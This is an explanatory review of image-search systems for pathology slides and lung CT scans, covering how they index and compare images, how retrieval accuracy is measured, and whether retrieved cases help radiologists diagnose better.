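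A network trained on everyday photographs converts each patch in the mosaic into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The software reduces this list to a barcode of ones and zeros, writing 1 where the next number is higher and 0 where it is lower. For example, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 becomes 101. To compare two barcodes, the computer counts the positions where they differ, called the Hamming distance. This is much faster than calculating a cosine, and the barcodes for a 700 MB slide can take up as little as 40 KB.

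To compare whole slides, Yottixel takes each patch q in the query's mosaic Q and finds the closest patch r in the candidate's mosaic R. The distance between the slides is the median of these smallest distances:

d(Q, R) = median over q of [min over r of H(q, r)]

H is the Hamming distance. If the query had three patches, with closest matches at distances of 10, 14 and 90, the distance between the slides would be the median, 14. The third patch has no real counterpart in the other slide, but this doesn't affect the median.

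That is useful when the odd patch shows a fold in the tissue or a pen mark, but it is a serious drawback when the patch shows the cancer. Suppose a lymph node contains a small metastasis that fills five of the 80 patches in its mosaic. The other 75 will closely match patches from a healthy lymph node, so the median will hardly change. Because 95% of the patches are discarded, a very small tumour could also be left out of the mosaic by chance, especially if its colour resembles that of the surrounding tissue.

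The barcode also discards information, because it records the direction of each change but not its size. The list 0.2, 0.21, 0.20, 0.9 gives 101 too, although its first three numbers are almost equal.

Kalra's team expected pathologists to search mainly with a small region rather than a whole slide. For whole-slide searches, the team found that a fraction of the mosaic usually worked as well as all of it. A search for one region needs more patches, because the matching tissue has to be among the patches the software kept.

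### Faster search and the use of diagnoses

Yottixel compares the query with every slide in the archive, so searches slow down as the archive grows. *Fast and scalable search of whole-slide images via self-supervised deep learning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) presents SISH, also known as FISH, which is designed to avoid this slowdown. SISH builds a mosaic and barcodes much as Yottixel does, but it also gives every patch a whole number that works rather like a library shelf mark.

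To produce the number, a network encodes the patch as a grid of codes, chosen from a set of 128 that it learned by compressing and rebuilding patches. The software sums the grid at three levels of detail and places the coarsest sum in the leading digits. Similar patches should get nearby numbers. SISH finds the query's place in the sequence, checks a fixed number of neighbours on either side, and keeps those with similar barcodes. In an archive of 13.4 million patches, a search took 0.32 seconds on average, compared with 74.55 seconds for Yottixel.

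Two similar patches can still get numbers that are far apart, because a slight difference in the coarsest sum changes the leading digits. So SISH also searches around several altered versions of the query's number. Chen's team acknowledges that this may not be enough when the query has a large mosaic, since the software may have to visit many neighbours to find all the good candidates.

SISH now has a list of similar archive patches for each patch in the query, and it uses the diagnoses in each list to estimate how useful that list is. Ordinary fat appears on slides of almost every disease, so a patch of fat retrieves a mixture of diagnoses, while a patch of tumour should retrieve mostly one. SISH measures the mixture with entropy, which is zero if all the results share a diagnosis and rises as the diagnoses become more varied. It favours the patches with the lowest entropy.

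It also removes results whose diagnosis differs from the majority among a patch's top five. This can raise the share of retrieved cases with the right diagnosis, but it also removes some look-alikes with other diagnoses, which the pathologists in Cai's study asked for.

*RetCCL* also searches patch by patch and ranks the results by entropy. To form the mosaic, it groups patches by their embeddings instead of their colours, so the groups should reflect tissue structure more than stain strength. It also compares full embeddings by cosine similarity, which preserves detail that a barcode loses but requires more storage and computation.

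Researchers disagree about whether these changes were improvements. In *Analysis and Validation of Image Search Engines in Histopathology*, Lahr, Alfasly and colleagues (2024) concluded that SISH was inefficient and inconsistent, that *RetCCL*'s system fell short in accuracy and efficiency, and that Yottixel was fast and moderately accurate. Their senior author, Hamid Tizhoosh, is one of Yottixel's developers, so the assessment isn't neutral. But their complaint that developers focus on speed and neglect storage is reasonable, since many laboratories can't afford to store the slides themselves, let alone a large index.

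### One embedding for a whole slide

The most drastic way to compress a slide is to represent it by a single embedding. The simplest method averages the embeddings of all the slide's patches, but this can hide a small tumour. If healthy patches had the embedding (1, 0) and tumour patches had (0, 1), a slide with 5% tumour would average (0.95, 0.05), and its cosine similarity to a completely healthy slide would be 0.999.

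An attention network replaces the plain average with a weighted one. Liu, Wally and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Diagnostic-Driven Whole-Slide Image Retrieval for Pathology Archives*, describe a search system called CLEAR-WSI that works this way:

Z = β₁h₁ + … + βₙhₙ

The patch embeddings are h₁ to hₙ, the weights β₁ to βₙ add up to 1, and Z is the embedding of the slide. The network learns the weights from slides with known diagnoses, so it gives more weight to patches that help predict the diagnosis. If the tumour patches in the example received 80% of the total weight, Z would be (0.2, 0.8), and the similarity to the healthy slide would fall to 0.24.

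The weights depend on the task the network was trained on. A network trained to find metastases may give little weight to an unusual inflammation that a pathologist wants to match. However good the weights are, one embedding has to describe the whole slide, so it can't record that two quite different patterns lie side by side.

Like ASSERT, CLEAR-WSI predicts a diagnosis for the query and then shows only archive slides with the same predicted diagnosis, so it has the same weakness when the prediction is wrong. Its archive also stores predicted diagnoses instead of reference diagnoses, and the system adds each query to the archive with its own prediction. A misclassified slide can therefore be retrieved later as an example of the wrong diagnosis. A hospital could avoid this by storing the confirmed diagnosis once it is available.

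Slide-level foundation models such as Prov-GigaPath and TITAN, which learned from large slide collections, are meant to produce an embedding that isn't tied to one diagnostic task. TITAN relates every patch on a slide to every other patch, so the computation it needs rises with the square of the number of patches. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment*, found that TITAN sometimes needed more than the 80 GB of memory on their graphics processor for a single slide. Without a graphics processor, it took from about 10 to more than 17 minutes per slide. They left TITAN out of their comparison for this reason, so their results can't show whether their own system, PathSearch, finds better cases than TITAN does.

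### PathSearch and searching with words

PathSearch is a compromise between a mosaic and a single embedding. It represents each slide by 16 lists of numbers, called tokens. Each token is an average of all the patch embeddings, weighted differently from the others. One token might come to represent mostly tumour and another mostly inflamed tissue, although nobody assigns these roles. A penalty during training discourages the tokens from becoming copies of one another.

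The software converts the tokens to binary codes and compares two slides by the median of the closest matches, as Yottixel does. Every patch contributes to the tokens, so the software can't miss a small tumour by selecting the wrong patches. But averaging can still hide the tumour if none of the 16 sets of weights emphasises its patches.

PathSearch also combines the tokens into one embedding for the slide and aligns it with the pathologist's report. Wang and colleagues collected 6,926 slides with their reports and had a language model shorten each report to at most 77 words, keeping only what a pathologist could see on the slide. A second network turned each summary into an embedding of the same length as the slide's. They then trained the two networks together on batches of 128 slides, using a loss that was low when each slide's embedding was closer to its own report's embedding than to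 the other 127.

After this training, slides and text share one set of coordinates, so either can serve as the query. A pathologist can type a description of a tumour and retrieve slides that fit it. When the team entered a description of squamous cell carcinoma of the lung, four of the top five slides showed that cancer, and the fifth showed lung adenocarcinoma. Text search is convenient for a pathologist who knows what she is looking for, but the image is the better query when she is puzzled by a slide and may not know what to type.

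Aligning slides with reports also trains the network to emphasize what pathologists write down. Chen's team points out that a report captures only a tiny part of what a slide contains, often little beyond what the diagnosis required. A pattern that reports rarely mention will probably have little influence on the slide's embedding.

To find similar slides, PathSearch puts the distance between the tokens and the distance between the slide embeddings on the same scale, then adds them. Including the tokens improved the accuracy of the first result by an average of only 1.6% across eight tasks, compared with using the slide embedding alone. The number of tokens also made little difference. In a test on 257 slides, using 16 tokens did better than using 8 or 48 by only one slide.

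*WILSON* (2026) describes a different way of linking slides and text. The method assembles views of the tissue at several magnifications into one composite image and aligns this image with the report. Its first result was correct more often than that of PRISM, a considerably larger model, but the difference shrank as the researchers counted more results. A doctor who looks at five or ten cases would therefore see less improvement than one who looks only at the first.

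### What a search costs

Using a fixed number of tokens per slide can greatly reduce the number of comparisons in a search. If a slide has P patches and the system keeps a fraction f of them as a mosaic, comparing two mosaics of this size takes (fP)² comparisons. With 10,000 patches and a fraction of 5%, that is 500 × 500 = 250,000 comparisons for each candidate slide. PathSearch needs 16 × 16 = 256, however large the slides are. In an archive of 100,000 slides, one search would take 25 billion comparisons with mosaics and about 26 million with tokens.

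The example favours PathSearch because Yottixel's patches cover about 15 times as much tissue as PathSearch's, so a slide contains far fewer of them. In *Pan-Cancer Diagnostic Consensus Through Searching Archival Histopathology Images Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a large study with Yottixel, most slides had a mosaic of around 70 to 100 patches. With 100 patches per mosaic, Yottixel makes 10,000 comparisons per candidate, about 40 times as many as PathSearch, instead of the nearly 1,000 times in the example.

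The table compares these options with a single embedding. The storage figures assume 96 bytes for the binary code of each patch or token and 6 KB for each slide embedding, as in PathSearch.

| Stored for each slide | Comparisons per candidate slide | Storage per slide |
|---|---|---|
| 500 patches | 250,000 | 48 KB |
| 100 patches | 10,000 | 9.6 KB |
| 16 tokens and a slide embedding | 257 | 7.5 KB |
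| A slide embedding | 1 | 6 KB |

The software has to process the archive before anyone can search it, and the mosaic method does this faster. Yottixel sorts patches by colour, then runs the network only on those it selects, while PathSearch runs it on every patch. Wang's team measured about 48 seconds per slide when the network ran on a selected 10% of patches, and roughly two and a half times as long when it ran on all of them. At those speeds, one machine would need about a year and a half to process a million slides with the mosaic method and nearly four years with PathSearch. A hospital can divide the work among several machines and only has to do it once. Kalra's team recommends building the software into the scanner so that it indexes new slides as soon as they are scanned.

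Roesel's team instead kept every patch. Their archive of 137 salivary gland tumours contains about 3.2 million patches, and the software sorts them into roughly 1,800 groups by how similar their embeddings are. A search examines only the groups nearest to the query, about a fifth of the total. To save space, the software cuts each embedding into short pieces and replaces each piece with the closest of 256 standard ones. With Atlas2, this shrinks the index from about 26 GB to 0.4 GB. The search can miss a good match in a group it didn't examine, and the standard pieces blur small differences between patches.

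Even a tiny tumour stays in the archive, and the pathologist can search for it by drawing a box around similar tissue. If the box contains different kinds of tissue, the software searches for each kind separately. It then scores every archived case on whether the case contains a match for each part of the query and whether several of its patches support the match, so one coincidental resemblance counts for less. The pathologist can open the retrieved slide at the matching patches and judge them herself.

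*Web engine for tumor pathology image retrievals on massive scales* reports a search of this kind across 11,232 slides, using image regions as queries. Larger archives should be feasible. Kalra reports that a mid-size laboratory produces hundreds of thousands of slides a year. At the index size per slide that Roesel reports, 300,000 slides would need around 125 GB, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. PathSearch would need about 2 GB, but its tokens describe whole slides, so they are poorly suited to finding one small region that resembles another.

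## Are the retrieved cases similar in the way an expert needs?

The archive image whose embedding is nearest to the query's can still be useless to the doctor. To test for this, most researchers count how often the retrieved cases have the same diagnosis as the query, which a computer can do once the archive has reference diagnoses. Others ask experts how alike the images look. The two tests can disagree because different diseases can look alike and the same disease can look different in two patients.

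### Scoring a list of retrieved cases

Suppose the query is a scan from a patient with hypersensitivity pneumonitis (H), and the archive also holds cases of usual interstitial pneumonia (U). Search A returns H, H, U, U, U, in that order. Search B returns U, U, H, H, H.

Top-1 accuracy counts only the first retrieved case, so search A is right and search B is wrong. A majority vote among the five cases gives the opposite result. A more lenient measure requires only one of the top k cases to have the correct diagnosis, so both searches succeed. Precision at k is the share of the top k cases with the correct diagnosis.

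Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) also gives credit for placing the right cases early:

nDCG = [Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] / [Σ 1 / log₂(i + 1)]

Both sums run over the ranks i from 1 to k, and relᵢ is 1 if the case at rank i has the right diagnosis and 0 if it doesn't. A correct case adds 1 at the first rank, 0.63 at the second, 0.5 at the third, 0.43 at the fourth and 0.39 at the fifth, so five correct cases would total 2.95. Search A totals 1.63, which gives an nDCG of 1.63/2.95 = 0.55, and search B totals 1.32, which gives 0.45.

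| Measure | Search A: H, H, U, U, U | Search B: U, U, H, H, H |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | Right | Wrong |
| Majority vote among five | Wrong | Right |
| Correct diagnosis among the top five | Yes | Yes |
| Precision at 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| nDCG at 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Developers can therefore make either search look better by choosing the measure. Having the correct diagnosis among the top k results is also the easiest measure to meet by luck. If a quarter of the archived cases have the same disease as the query, five cases drawn at random will include at least one with that disease 76% of the time.

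All of these measures count a U case as an error, even if it is the close look-alike a radiologist needs for her differential diagnosis. Five H cases would get a perfect score but give her nothing to compare. Hegde, Hipp and colleagues (2019) make a related argument in *Similar image search for histopathology* about SMILY, Google's search tool for pathology slides. They think a search tool should return a range of results instead of the closest matches on one criterion, because it has no information about whether the user wants the same stain, the same tissue structure or the same kind of lesion.

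### Skin images: a search against a classifier

In 2018, Tschandl and colleagues reported an early test of diagnosis agreement, comparing their search of dermatoscopic photographs with a classifier built on the same network. For the search, they used the share of retrieved images with each diagnosis as the probability of that diagnosis. With 16 retrieved images, the search's AUC for recognising skin cancer was 0.842, 0.806 and 0.852 in the three image collections, compared with 0.830, 0.810 and 0.847 for the classifier. None of the differences was statistically significant.

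The search also identified the specific diagnosis correctly about as often as the classifier did. In the two collections with three diagnoses, its best results were 76.2% and 75.9%, against 73.1% and 70.8% for the classifier. In the collection with eight diagnoses, its best result was 62.9%, against 64.5%. The team picked the best number of retrieved images after seeing the results, which slightly favours the search. Still, a system that shows cases instead of a diagnosis seems to lose little accuracy if it shows enough of them. With only two images, the AUC in the largest collection fell to 0.791.

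The same experiment shows that majority voting can miss many melanomas. In the smallest collection, a rule that called a lesion melanoma when at least half of the 16 retrieved images were melanomas caught 52% of the melanomas. Lowering the threshold to a quarter raised this to 84%, but reduced the share of harmless lesions correctly cleared from 90% to 68%. A dermatologist who sees four melanomas among the 16 retrieved images therefore has good reason to worry, even if the other 12 are moles.

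Search had a clearer advantage over classification for diseases that the network had never learned. On the collection with eight diagnoses, two networks trained on only three had mean average precisions of 0.184 and 0.198 as classifiers, and 0.368 and 0.403 as search engines. Mean average precision measures how well a system ranks the images with each diagnosis above all the others, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

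This worked only if the archive contained the five extra diseases. With an archive limited to the original three, the searches scored no higher than 0.200. Retraining the network on all eight diagnoses worked better, and the classifier then scored 0.598. Searching an archive that covers the relevant diseases is therefore a reasonable substitute when a hospital can't retrain the network, as is often the case for rare diseases. Tschandl's team called the work an exploratory pilot. MetaOptima, which funded it, sells a visual search tool to clinicians.

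### Rare tumours

Salivary gland tumours are a harder test because many types are rare and look alike. In October 2026, Roesel and colleagues used each of their 137 cases in turn as the query and searched the other 136. When a pathologist chose the region to match, the search with Atlas2 ranked a case of the same tumour type first 62.5% of the time, in the top three 76.7%, and in the top five 81.3%.

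These figures are averages that weight the 12 tumour types equally. Three types had only two cases each, so a single query from one of them can move the average by about four percentage points. Atlas2's apparent lead over the other three models, which scored between 72.9% and 77.6% for the top five, was not statistically significant with so few cases. One author co-founded Aignostics, which supplied Atlas2.

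Some of the rarest tumours were the easiest to find. The archive held two cases each of melanoma and carcinoid tumour, so each query had only one correct match, and all four models ranked it first every time. None of the models did this for basal cell adenocarcinoma, which also had two cases. Results were poor for the broad category "adenocarcinoma". Its F1 score, which combines how often the search is right when it suggests a diagnosis with the share of that diagnosis's cases it finds, ranged from 0.36 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Roesel's team suggests that a search can't be more precise than the labels used to score it.

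The labels can also be wrong. The team cites a Dutch series of salivary gland tumours in which expert reviewers disagreed with the original diagnosis in 8.3% of cases. A search that finds a matching tumour with the wrong label counts as a failure.

The pathologist's choice of region also seems to have helped. When software chose the region, the search with Atlas2 included the right type in its top five results about 75% of the time. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect result, the correct one had the higher Atlas2 similarity score only about three times in four, so a pathologist can't rely on a high score to confirm a match.

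### Slide archives with two to seven diagnoses

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues tested CLEAR-WSI against three older engines. Yottixel-K is Yottixel with a network trained on pathology slides. The table shows precision at 5.

| Task | Possible diagnoses | Yottixel-K | SISH | RetCCL | CLEAR-WSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastasis in a lymph node | 2 | 77.5% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| HER2 status of a breast cancer | 2 | 63.8% | 68.8% | 72.5% | 76.3% |
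| Breast lesion: benign, atypical or malignant | 3 | 54.1% | 66.9% | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| Breast lesion: exact type | 7 | 36.5% | 43.2% | 44.8% | 46.8% |

Scores fall as the number of diagnoses rises, partly because chance matches become rarer. With groups of equal size, a random search would be right half the time with two diagnoses and a seventh of the time with seven. The last row is therefore the most impressive relative to chance. Even so, more than half of the cases retrieved for a pathologist trying to diagnose a breast lesion have a different diagnosis from that lesion. Precision doesn't distinguish the close look-alikes among these from the irrelevant cases.

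CLEAR-WSI's nDCG (47.7% with seven diagnoses, for example) was close to its precision in every task. This suggests that the right cases were spread fairly evenly through the list, so a pathologist would gain little by looking only at the first one or two.

CLEAR-WSI's lead over *RetCCL* is also fragile. CLEAR-WSI adds each query to its archive, so it has more cases to search for later queries. With a fixed archive, its precision for the seven diagnoses averaged 44.0% over lists of one, three and five cases, compared with 43.9% for *RetCCL*. The HER2 test used only 16 slides, and both systems ranked a correct case first for 13 of them.

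The choice of network mattered far more. On the lymph node task, average precision was 70.0% when CLEAR-WSI used the patch network from Prov-GigaPath and 89.7% when it used UNI. Both are pathology foundation models, so a hospital can't assume that every such model will work well for image search. A network first trained on everyday photographs and then adapted to the task reached 69.0%, almost as high as Prov-GigaPath.

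Liu's team concedes that the dataset labels may not fully reflect the similarity that matters clinically. Testing this requires showing the results to experts.

### Asking experts whether the images look alike

Hegde and colleagues had three pathologists rate SMILY's search results without knowing how the software had chosen them. For a quarter of the queries, the pathologists saw random patches instead of real results. This control shows how many matches a generous rater would find by chance, and few other studies of this kind have one.

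On prostate slides, the pathologists found that 62.1% of SMILY's results shared a tissue feature with the query, such as an artery, a nerve or fat, compared with 26.8% of random results. With slides from the prostate, breast and colon, the figures were 57.8% and 18.3%. SMILY's network was trained on about 500 million photographs of animals, people and objects, but no pathology slides.

The team had first scored SMILY against labels that pathologists had drawn on the slides, and 62.0% of prostate queries had a match among the top five results. The raters' figure looks the same, but it counts individual results, while the label-based figure counts queries with at least one match. The raters' assessment was therefore considerably more favourable. One reason, according to Hegde's team, is that a patch can contain tissue its label doesn't mention. If a query shows fat and the search returns a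 patch with both fat and an artery, labelled only "artery", the label-based test counts an error where a pathologist sees a match.

But finding another artery is much easier than finding a tumour of the same type. For prostate cancer, the raters scored results from 0 to 100 and also considered the Gleason grade. SMILY averaged 61, against 30 for random results, but a patch showing cancer of the wrong grade still earned 50 points. The difference between grades 3 and 4 may decide whether a patient has surgery, and an average of 61 doesn't show that SMILY can help with that decision.

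In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, two chest radiologists rated how similar the whole scans of 50 patients with obstructive lung disease were to the five scans the search retrieved for each. They compared the amount, size and distribution of emphysema and the thickness of the airway walls. A score of 5 meant that all of these were similar, and 4 meant that two or three were.

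The radiologists gave 64.8% of the retrieved scans a 4 or 5. The share fell from 81% for the top-ranked scan to 50% for the fifth. They saw the five scans in random order, so they couldn't have guessed the ranking from a scan's position. The decline therefore suggests that the software's ranking roughly matches their own judgment of similarity. Each radiologist gave at least one scan a 4 or 5 for every patient, or for all but one.

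The result looks better than it is, partly because the archive contained a scan of each patient from about three years earlier, and the researchers had chosen patients whose lungs had hardly changed since. The search returned this earlier scan in the top five for about two thirds of the patients. If both radiologists gave all of these scans a 4 or 5, only about 59% of the scans from other patients reached that level. The study also didn't include randomly chosen scans for comparison, and these might often have earned a 4 because everyone in the archive had obstructive lung disease.

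The researchers also tested accuracy without needing a diagnosis, by checking whether the search found the same patient's earlier scan. It ranked that scan first for 40% of the patients and in the top three for 60%. The test is strict because a scan from another patient counts as wrong however similar it looks.

The ratings depend heavily on the kind of disease. In *Content-based CT image retrieval system using deep learning* (Terada, Higaki and colleagues, 2022), three radiologists rated nine retrieved scans for each of five lung patterns. All three gave every emphysema and honeycombing scan a 4 or 5 out of 5. For ground-glass opacity, a faint haze in the lung, one radiologist gave a 4 or 5 to three of the nine scans, another to two, and the third to none. For micronodules, which are tiny spots, each radiologist gave a 4 or 5 to only one scan.

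The search failed with micronodules because the software mistook 85% of the affected areas for normal lung. It also failed with ground-glass opacity, even though the software recognised patches of it about as well as patches of honeycombing, with F1 scores of 0.63 and 0.61. Most of the retrieved scans got a 2 or 3, which meant that the pattern was similar but lay in a different part of the lung. A search can therefore identify a sign correctly and still return scans that a radiologist doesn't consider alike.

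### How far experts agree with one another

In the obstructive lung disease study, one radiologist gave a 4 or 5 to 53.2% of the scans and the other to 76.4%. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, was 0.52, usually considered moderate. Terada's radiologists agreed much better, with pairwise values from 0.77 to 0.92.

*Histopathology Slide Indexing and Search* (Shang, Nasr and colleagues, 2023; later published in NEJM AI) reports an independent test of four slide search engines. The seven pathologists who judged the quality of the results agreed far less than Terada's radiologists did. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.131, only slightly better than chance. The two studies used different kinds of kappa, which aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. The gap is probably due largely to the questions, because Terada's radiologists compared one named pattern and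 its location, whereas the quality of a search result depends on what each pathologist would want to use it for.

If experts don't agree on which results are good, developers can't train a network to satisfy all of them, and researchers can't infer much from two or three experts' favourable ratings about what another expert would think.

### Independent tests of slide search engines

The seven pathologists did agree that the engines had shortcomings. They found the results low to average in quality, with several visible errors, according to Medical Xpress (2024). The engines also did worse on slides that were new to them. Shang told CLP Magazine that some were less than 50% accurate, which she considers unsuitable for clinical practice. The developers' own reports are more favourable. Kalra and colleagues, for example, wrote that Yottixel was highly accurate and that its ranking of results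 agreed well with human judgement.

Lahr and colleagues reached a similarly sober conclusion with slides from the Mayo Clinic, although their group includes one of Yottixel's developers. The original Yottixel did best on liver, skin and bowel slides, with an average F1 score of 70% when the diagnosis was decided by a vote among the five most similar slides. For 16 types of breast tumour plus normal tissue, Yottixel-K did best when only the most similar slide counted, with an F1 score of 56%, compared with 17% for SISH and 1% for RetCCL. On a public set of prostate slides with six grades of cancer, no engine exceeded 37%. The team judged such accuracy too low for clinical use.

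Some of these tests were unreasonably hard. Several breast tumour types had only one slide, so when that slide was the query, the archive held no correct answer. The bowel slides fell into three groups: polyps that later came back, polyps that didn't, and polyps next to a cancer. These labels describe what later happened to the patient or what the surrounding tissue contained, and the polyp itself may not show the difference.

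The liver test had the opposite problem. The engines had to separate alcoholic from non-alcoholic fatty liver disease, and they scored highest on this task, at up to 77%. But doctors had identified the alcoholic cases partly from the patients' histories, and the non-alcoholic cases came from severely obese people having weight-loss surgery. An engine could have scored well by detecting some other difference between the two groups.

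The engines' developers disagree about whose tests to trust. *On Image Search in Histopathology* (2024), a review by Yottixel's developers Hamid Tizhoosh and Liron Pantanowitz, criticises the evidence for SISH and *RetCCL*. Both engines were trained and tested on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, and Tizhoosh and Pantanowitz could not verify that the training and test slides were strictly separate. If a network was trained on a test slide, its score will be too high. *Web engine for tumor pathology image retrievals on massive scales* also used a network trained on this collection, but avoided the risk by having three pathologists judge results from a different archive, at the US National Cancer Institute.

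Lahr's team also reports that it couldn't reproduce the improvements of up to 45% over Yottixel that SISH's developers claimed. SISH failed to process 569 of the 1,000 prostate slides, and the team left these out when calculating SISH's accuracy.

A later comparison by Liu and colleagues almost reversed the Mayo Clinic's ranking. Of the three older engines, *RetCCL* was the most accurate on all four tasks and Yottixel-K the least. The two studies used different slides and different software. Because *RetCCL*'s developers had published only their network, Lahr's team had to rebuild the rest of the engine. Liu's team used a public version from Jacob Luber, a co-author of the Shang study. An engine's ranking may therefore depend as much on who rebuilt it and which slides they tested it on as on the search method itself.

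## Do radiologists diagnose better with retrieved cases?

A good retrieval score doesn't show that radiologists diagnose better with the retrieved cases. In the early experiment that tested this most cleanly, seeing similar breast masses raised readers' AUC by only about 0.01. Studies of neural-network search have reported much larger gains, in one case from 30% to 85% correct diagnoses. One reason is that the mammogram readers only had to choose between benign and malignant, while readers of scarred-lung scans choose among dozens of diseases, some of which they may never have seen. The way researchers made the comparison probably also accounts for a good part of the largest gains.

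*Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis* (Choe, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in Seoul in which eight readers diagnosed 80 chest CTs from patients with interstitial lung disease, a group of diseases that inflame or scar the lung tissue. In a second session two weeks later, the readers also saw the three most similar scans in the archive, with their diagnoses. Accuracy rose from 46.1% (95% CI 37.1% to 55.3%) to 60.9% (95% CI 51.8% to 69.3%), and all eight readers improved. The confidence intervals are wide, but the same readers diagnosed the same scans both times, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

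The readers also agreed more with one another, with Fleiss' kappa rising from 0.32 to 0.47. Part of this increase could occur even with a poor search. The software compared the extent and distribution of disease in the lungs, so it retrieved the same three cases for every reader of a given scan. Readers who followed those cases moved towards the same answer, whether or not it was correct.

### Four diseases to choose from

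The archive in Seoul covered 288 patients but only four diseases. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, 98 had usual interstitial pneumonia, 101 had nonspecific interstitial pneumonia, 40 had cryptogenic organizing pneumonia and 49 had chronic hypersensitivity pneumonitis. The 80 test scans came from these patients, so the search could only suggest diseases that were in the test.

After a few dozen searches that return only four diagnoses, a reader can work out that the test probably contains no others. In a clinic, the reader would also have to consider sarcoidosis, smoking-related disease and many other possibilities. Even a single search narrows the choice. One test patient had nonspecific interstitial pneumonia, which four readers at first mistook for smoking-related disease or chronic hypersensitivity pneumonitis. The search returned three cases of nonspecific interstitial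 pneumonia, and all four then gave the correct diagnosis. The archive had no cases of smoking-related disease, so a reader who suspected it could not have found one to compare.

Readers could also have scored well by copying the search's answers. *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, a 2025 study from Emory University in Atlanta, gives the accuracy of Choe's software as 80% for matching the disease of the query. A reader who always adopted the search's answer would therefore have scored about 80%, compared with the 61% that the eight readers reached. They clearly did not copy it every time, but the experiment can't separate what they gained by comparing the images from what they gained by reading the labels.

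In a later study by several of the same researchers, *Influence of content-based image retrieval on the accuracy and inter-reader agreement* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists classified how well 321 scans fitted the pattern of usual interstitial pneumonia, first without the tool and then with it. A short list of answers is less of a problem in this narrower task, because radiologists in a clinic have to choose from the same few categories. Coreline Soft, a company with a related product, reports in its summary of the study that accuracy and agreement both improved significantly, most of all for scans with an intermediate likelihood of the disease.

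### Memory against a reference work

Haubold, Zeng and colleagues (2023, *AI co-pilot*) tested a prototype of Similar Patient Search, a Siemens product, at University Hospital Essen. The prototype's archive covered 621 patients with 69 lung diseases. The user draws around an abnormal area, and the software lists the eight most similar diseases, with example images and an entry from a medical reference work for each.

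Five radiology residents in their first three years of training diagnosed 50 CTs without the retrieval tool, and again with it at least three months later. They could name up to three diseases per scan from a list of 85. On average, they included the correct one for 9.2 scans (18%) without the tool and 16.8 (34%) with it. Their score on a measure that deducted points for wrong extra diagnoses rose from 17.6 to 32.0 out of a possible 150, an 82% increase from a low base.

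Pogarell, Bayerl and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System*, tested the Siemens product in Erlangen, also with 50 CTs and up to three diagnoses per scan. Three final-year medical students improved from 30.0% to 85.3%, and three residents with at least three years of experience improved from 60.7% to 93.3%. The two rounds were two months apart. Both papers have co-authors from Siemens.

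In both experiments, readers relied on memory alone in the first round and had a ranked list of diseases, similar images and a textbook in the second. Any of these could have produced the gain. A resident who has forgotten what pulmonary alveolar proteinosis looks like might have recognised it just as well after five minutes with a book. Radiologists in a clinic look up unfamiliar diseases, so comparing the tool with memory alone credits it with diagnoses they would have reached anyway. Haubold's team accepts that the study can't show whether the tool helps residents more than well-written books would.

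The two teams tested nearly the same product, so the gap between 34% and 93% must come largely from differences in the readers and the test scans. Pogarell's team searched the hospital's records for diseases that the archive contained, then picked representative examples. Its readers learned each patient's main symptoms and whether the patient smoked. In the second round, they could also filter the results by traits such as "chronic" or "infectious". Haubold's residents were less experienced and learned only the patient's age and sex. Haubold's team also deliberately chose scans that covered a broad range of complex diseases. A hospital that installs the tool will see both typical and puzzling scans, so neither figure predicts how often its radiologists would be right.

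Allowing three answers makes lucky guesses more likely, especially when the software has narrowed the choice to eight diseases. If the correct disease were always on the list, a person who picked three at random would include it 37.5% of the time, slightly more often than the residents in Essen did. The score that penalised wrong extra diagnoses is a better guide. A person picking at random from such a list would earn at most 25 points, by naming two diseases each time. The residents' 32 points suggest that they used some judgment when choosing from the results.

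### Reading the same scan twice

The readers in Seoul, Essen and Erlangen all diagnosed their scans first without the tool and later with it. A radiologist can do better at a second reading for reasons unrelated to the tool. She has another chance to notice a faint sign, and she may have reconsidered her first answer. A resident has also learned more in the meantime. Radiologists also know which round is meant to show an improvement, and may try harder in it.

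To limit these effects, researchers leave a washout period between the rounds so that readers can forget the scans, though they may still remember some. The general practitioners in the 1988 experiment by Norman and colleagues did better on skin slides they had seen at least four weeks earlier than on new ones. The two weeks in Choe's study may therefore be too short, particularly for an unusual scan. However, remembering a scan doesn't always make the tool look better. The readers in Essen and Erlangen never learned the correct answers, so a reader who recognised a scan might have repeated her earlier mistake.

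A long washout creates a different problem, because readers keep learning. Between rounds, Haubold's team kept the residents away from posts dedicated to lung and chest surgery patients. The team also checked the residents' reports from that period and found that none had diagnosed any of the test diseases in another patient. None of the three studies used the usual solution, which is to have half the readers start with the tool and half without it, so that learning helps both conditions equally.

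The team in Essen instead added two rounds a year later, in which three of the residents read the scans without the tool and then, on the same day, with it. Their scores did not rise significantly in the round without the tool, but they did rise when the residents got it back, so steady learning probably doesn't explain the original gain. In the last round, the residents used the tool while taking an immediate second look at the scans, so the effects of the two can't be completely separated.

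The Emory study gives a rough measure of the effect of repetition alone. It used a later version of the Siemens tool, with an archive of more than 800 CTs covering 78 diseases. A third-year and a fifth-year resident each read two sets of 14 scans twice, and could consult other sources throughout. They first read one set without the search tool, then had to use it when they reread the set six weeks later. For the other set, the tool was optional both times.

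On the set where using the tool was optional, the residents gave the correct diagnosis in 15 of 28 readings in each round. Their median time per scan fell from 159 seconds in the first round to 102.5 in the second, although they used the tool for 15 readings instead of 18. Repetition and practice with the software thus made them much faster but no more accurate, though with so few readings, a small gain in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

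On the other set, correct diagnoses rose from 10 of 28 (35.7%) without the tool to 13 of 28 (46.4%) with it. The third-year resident accounted for all three additional correct diagnoses, while the fifth-year resident got five of 14 right both times. The number of high-confidence readings stayed at nine of 28, and low-confidence readings fell from 13 to eight.

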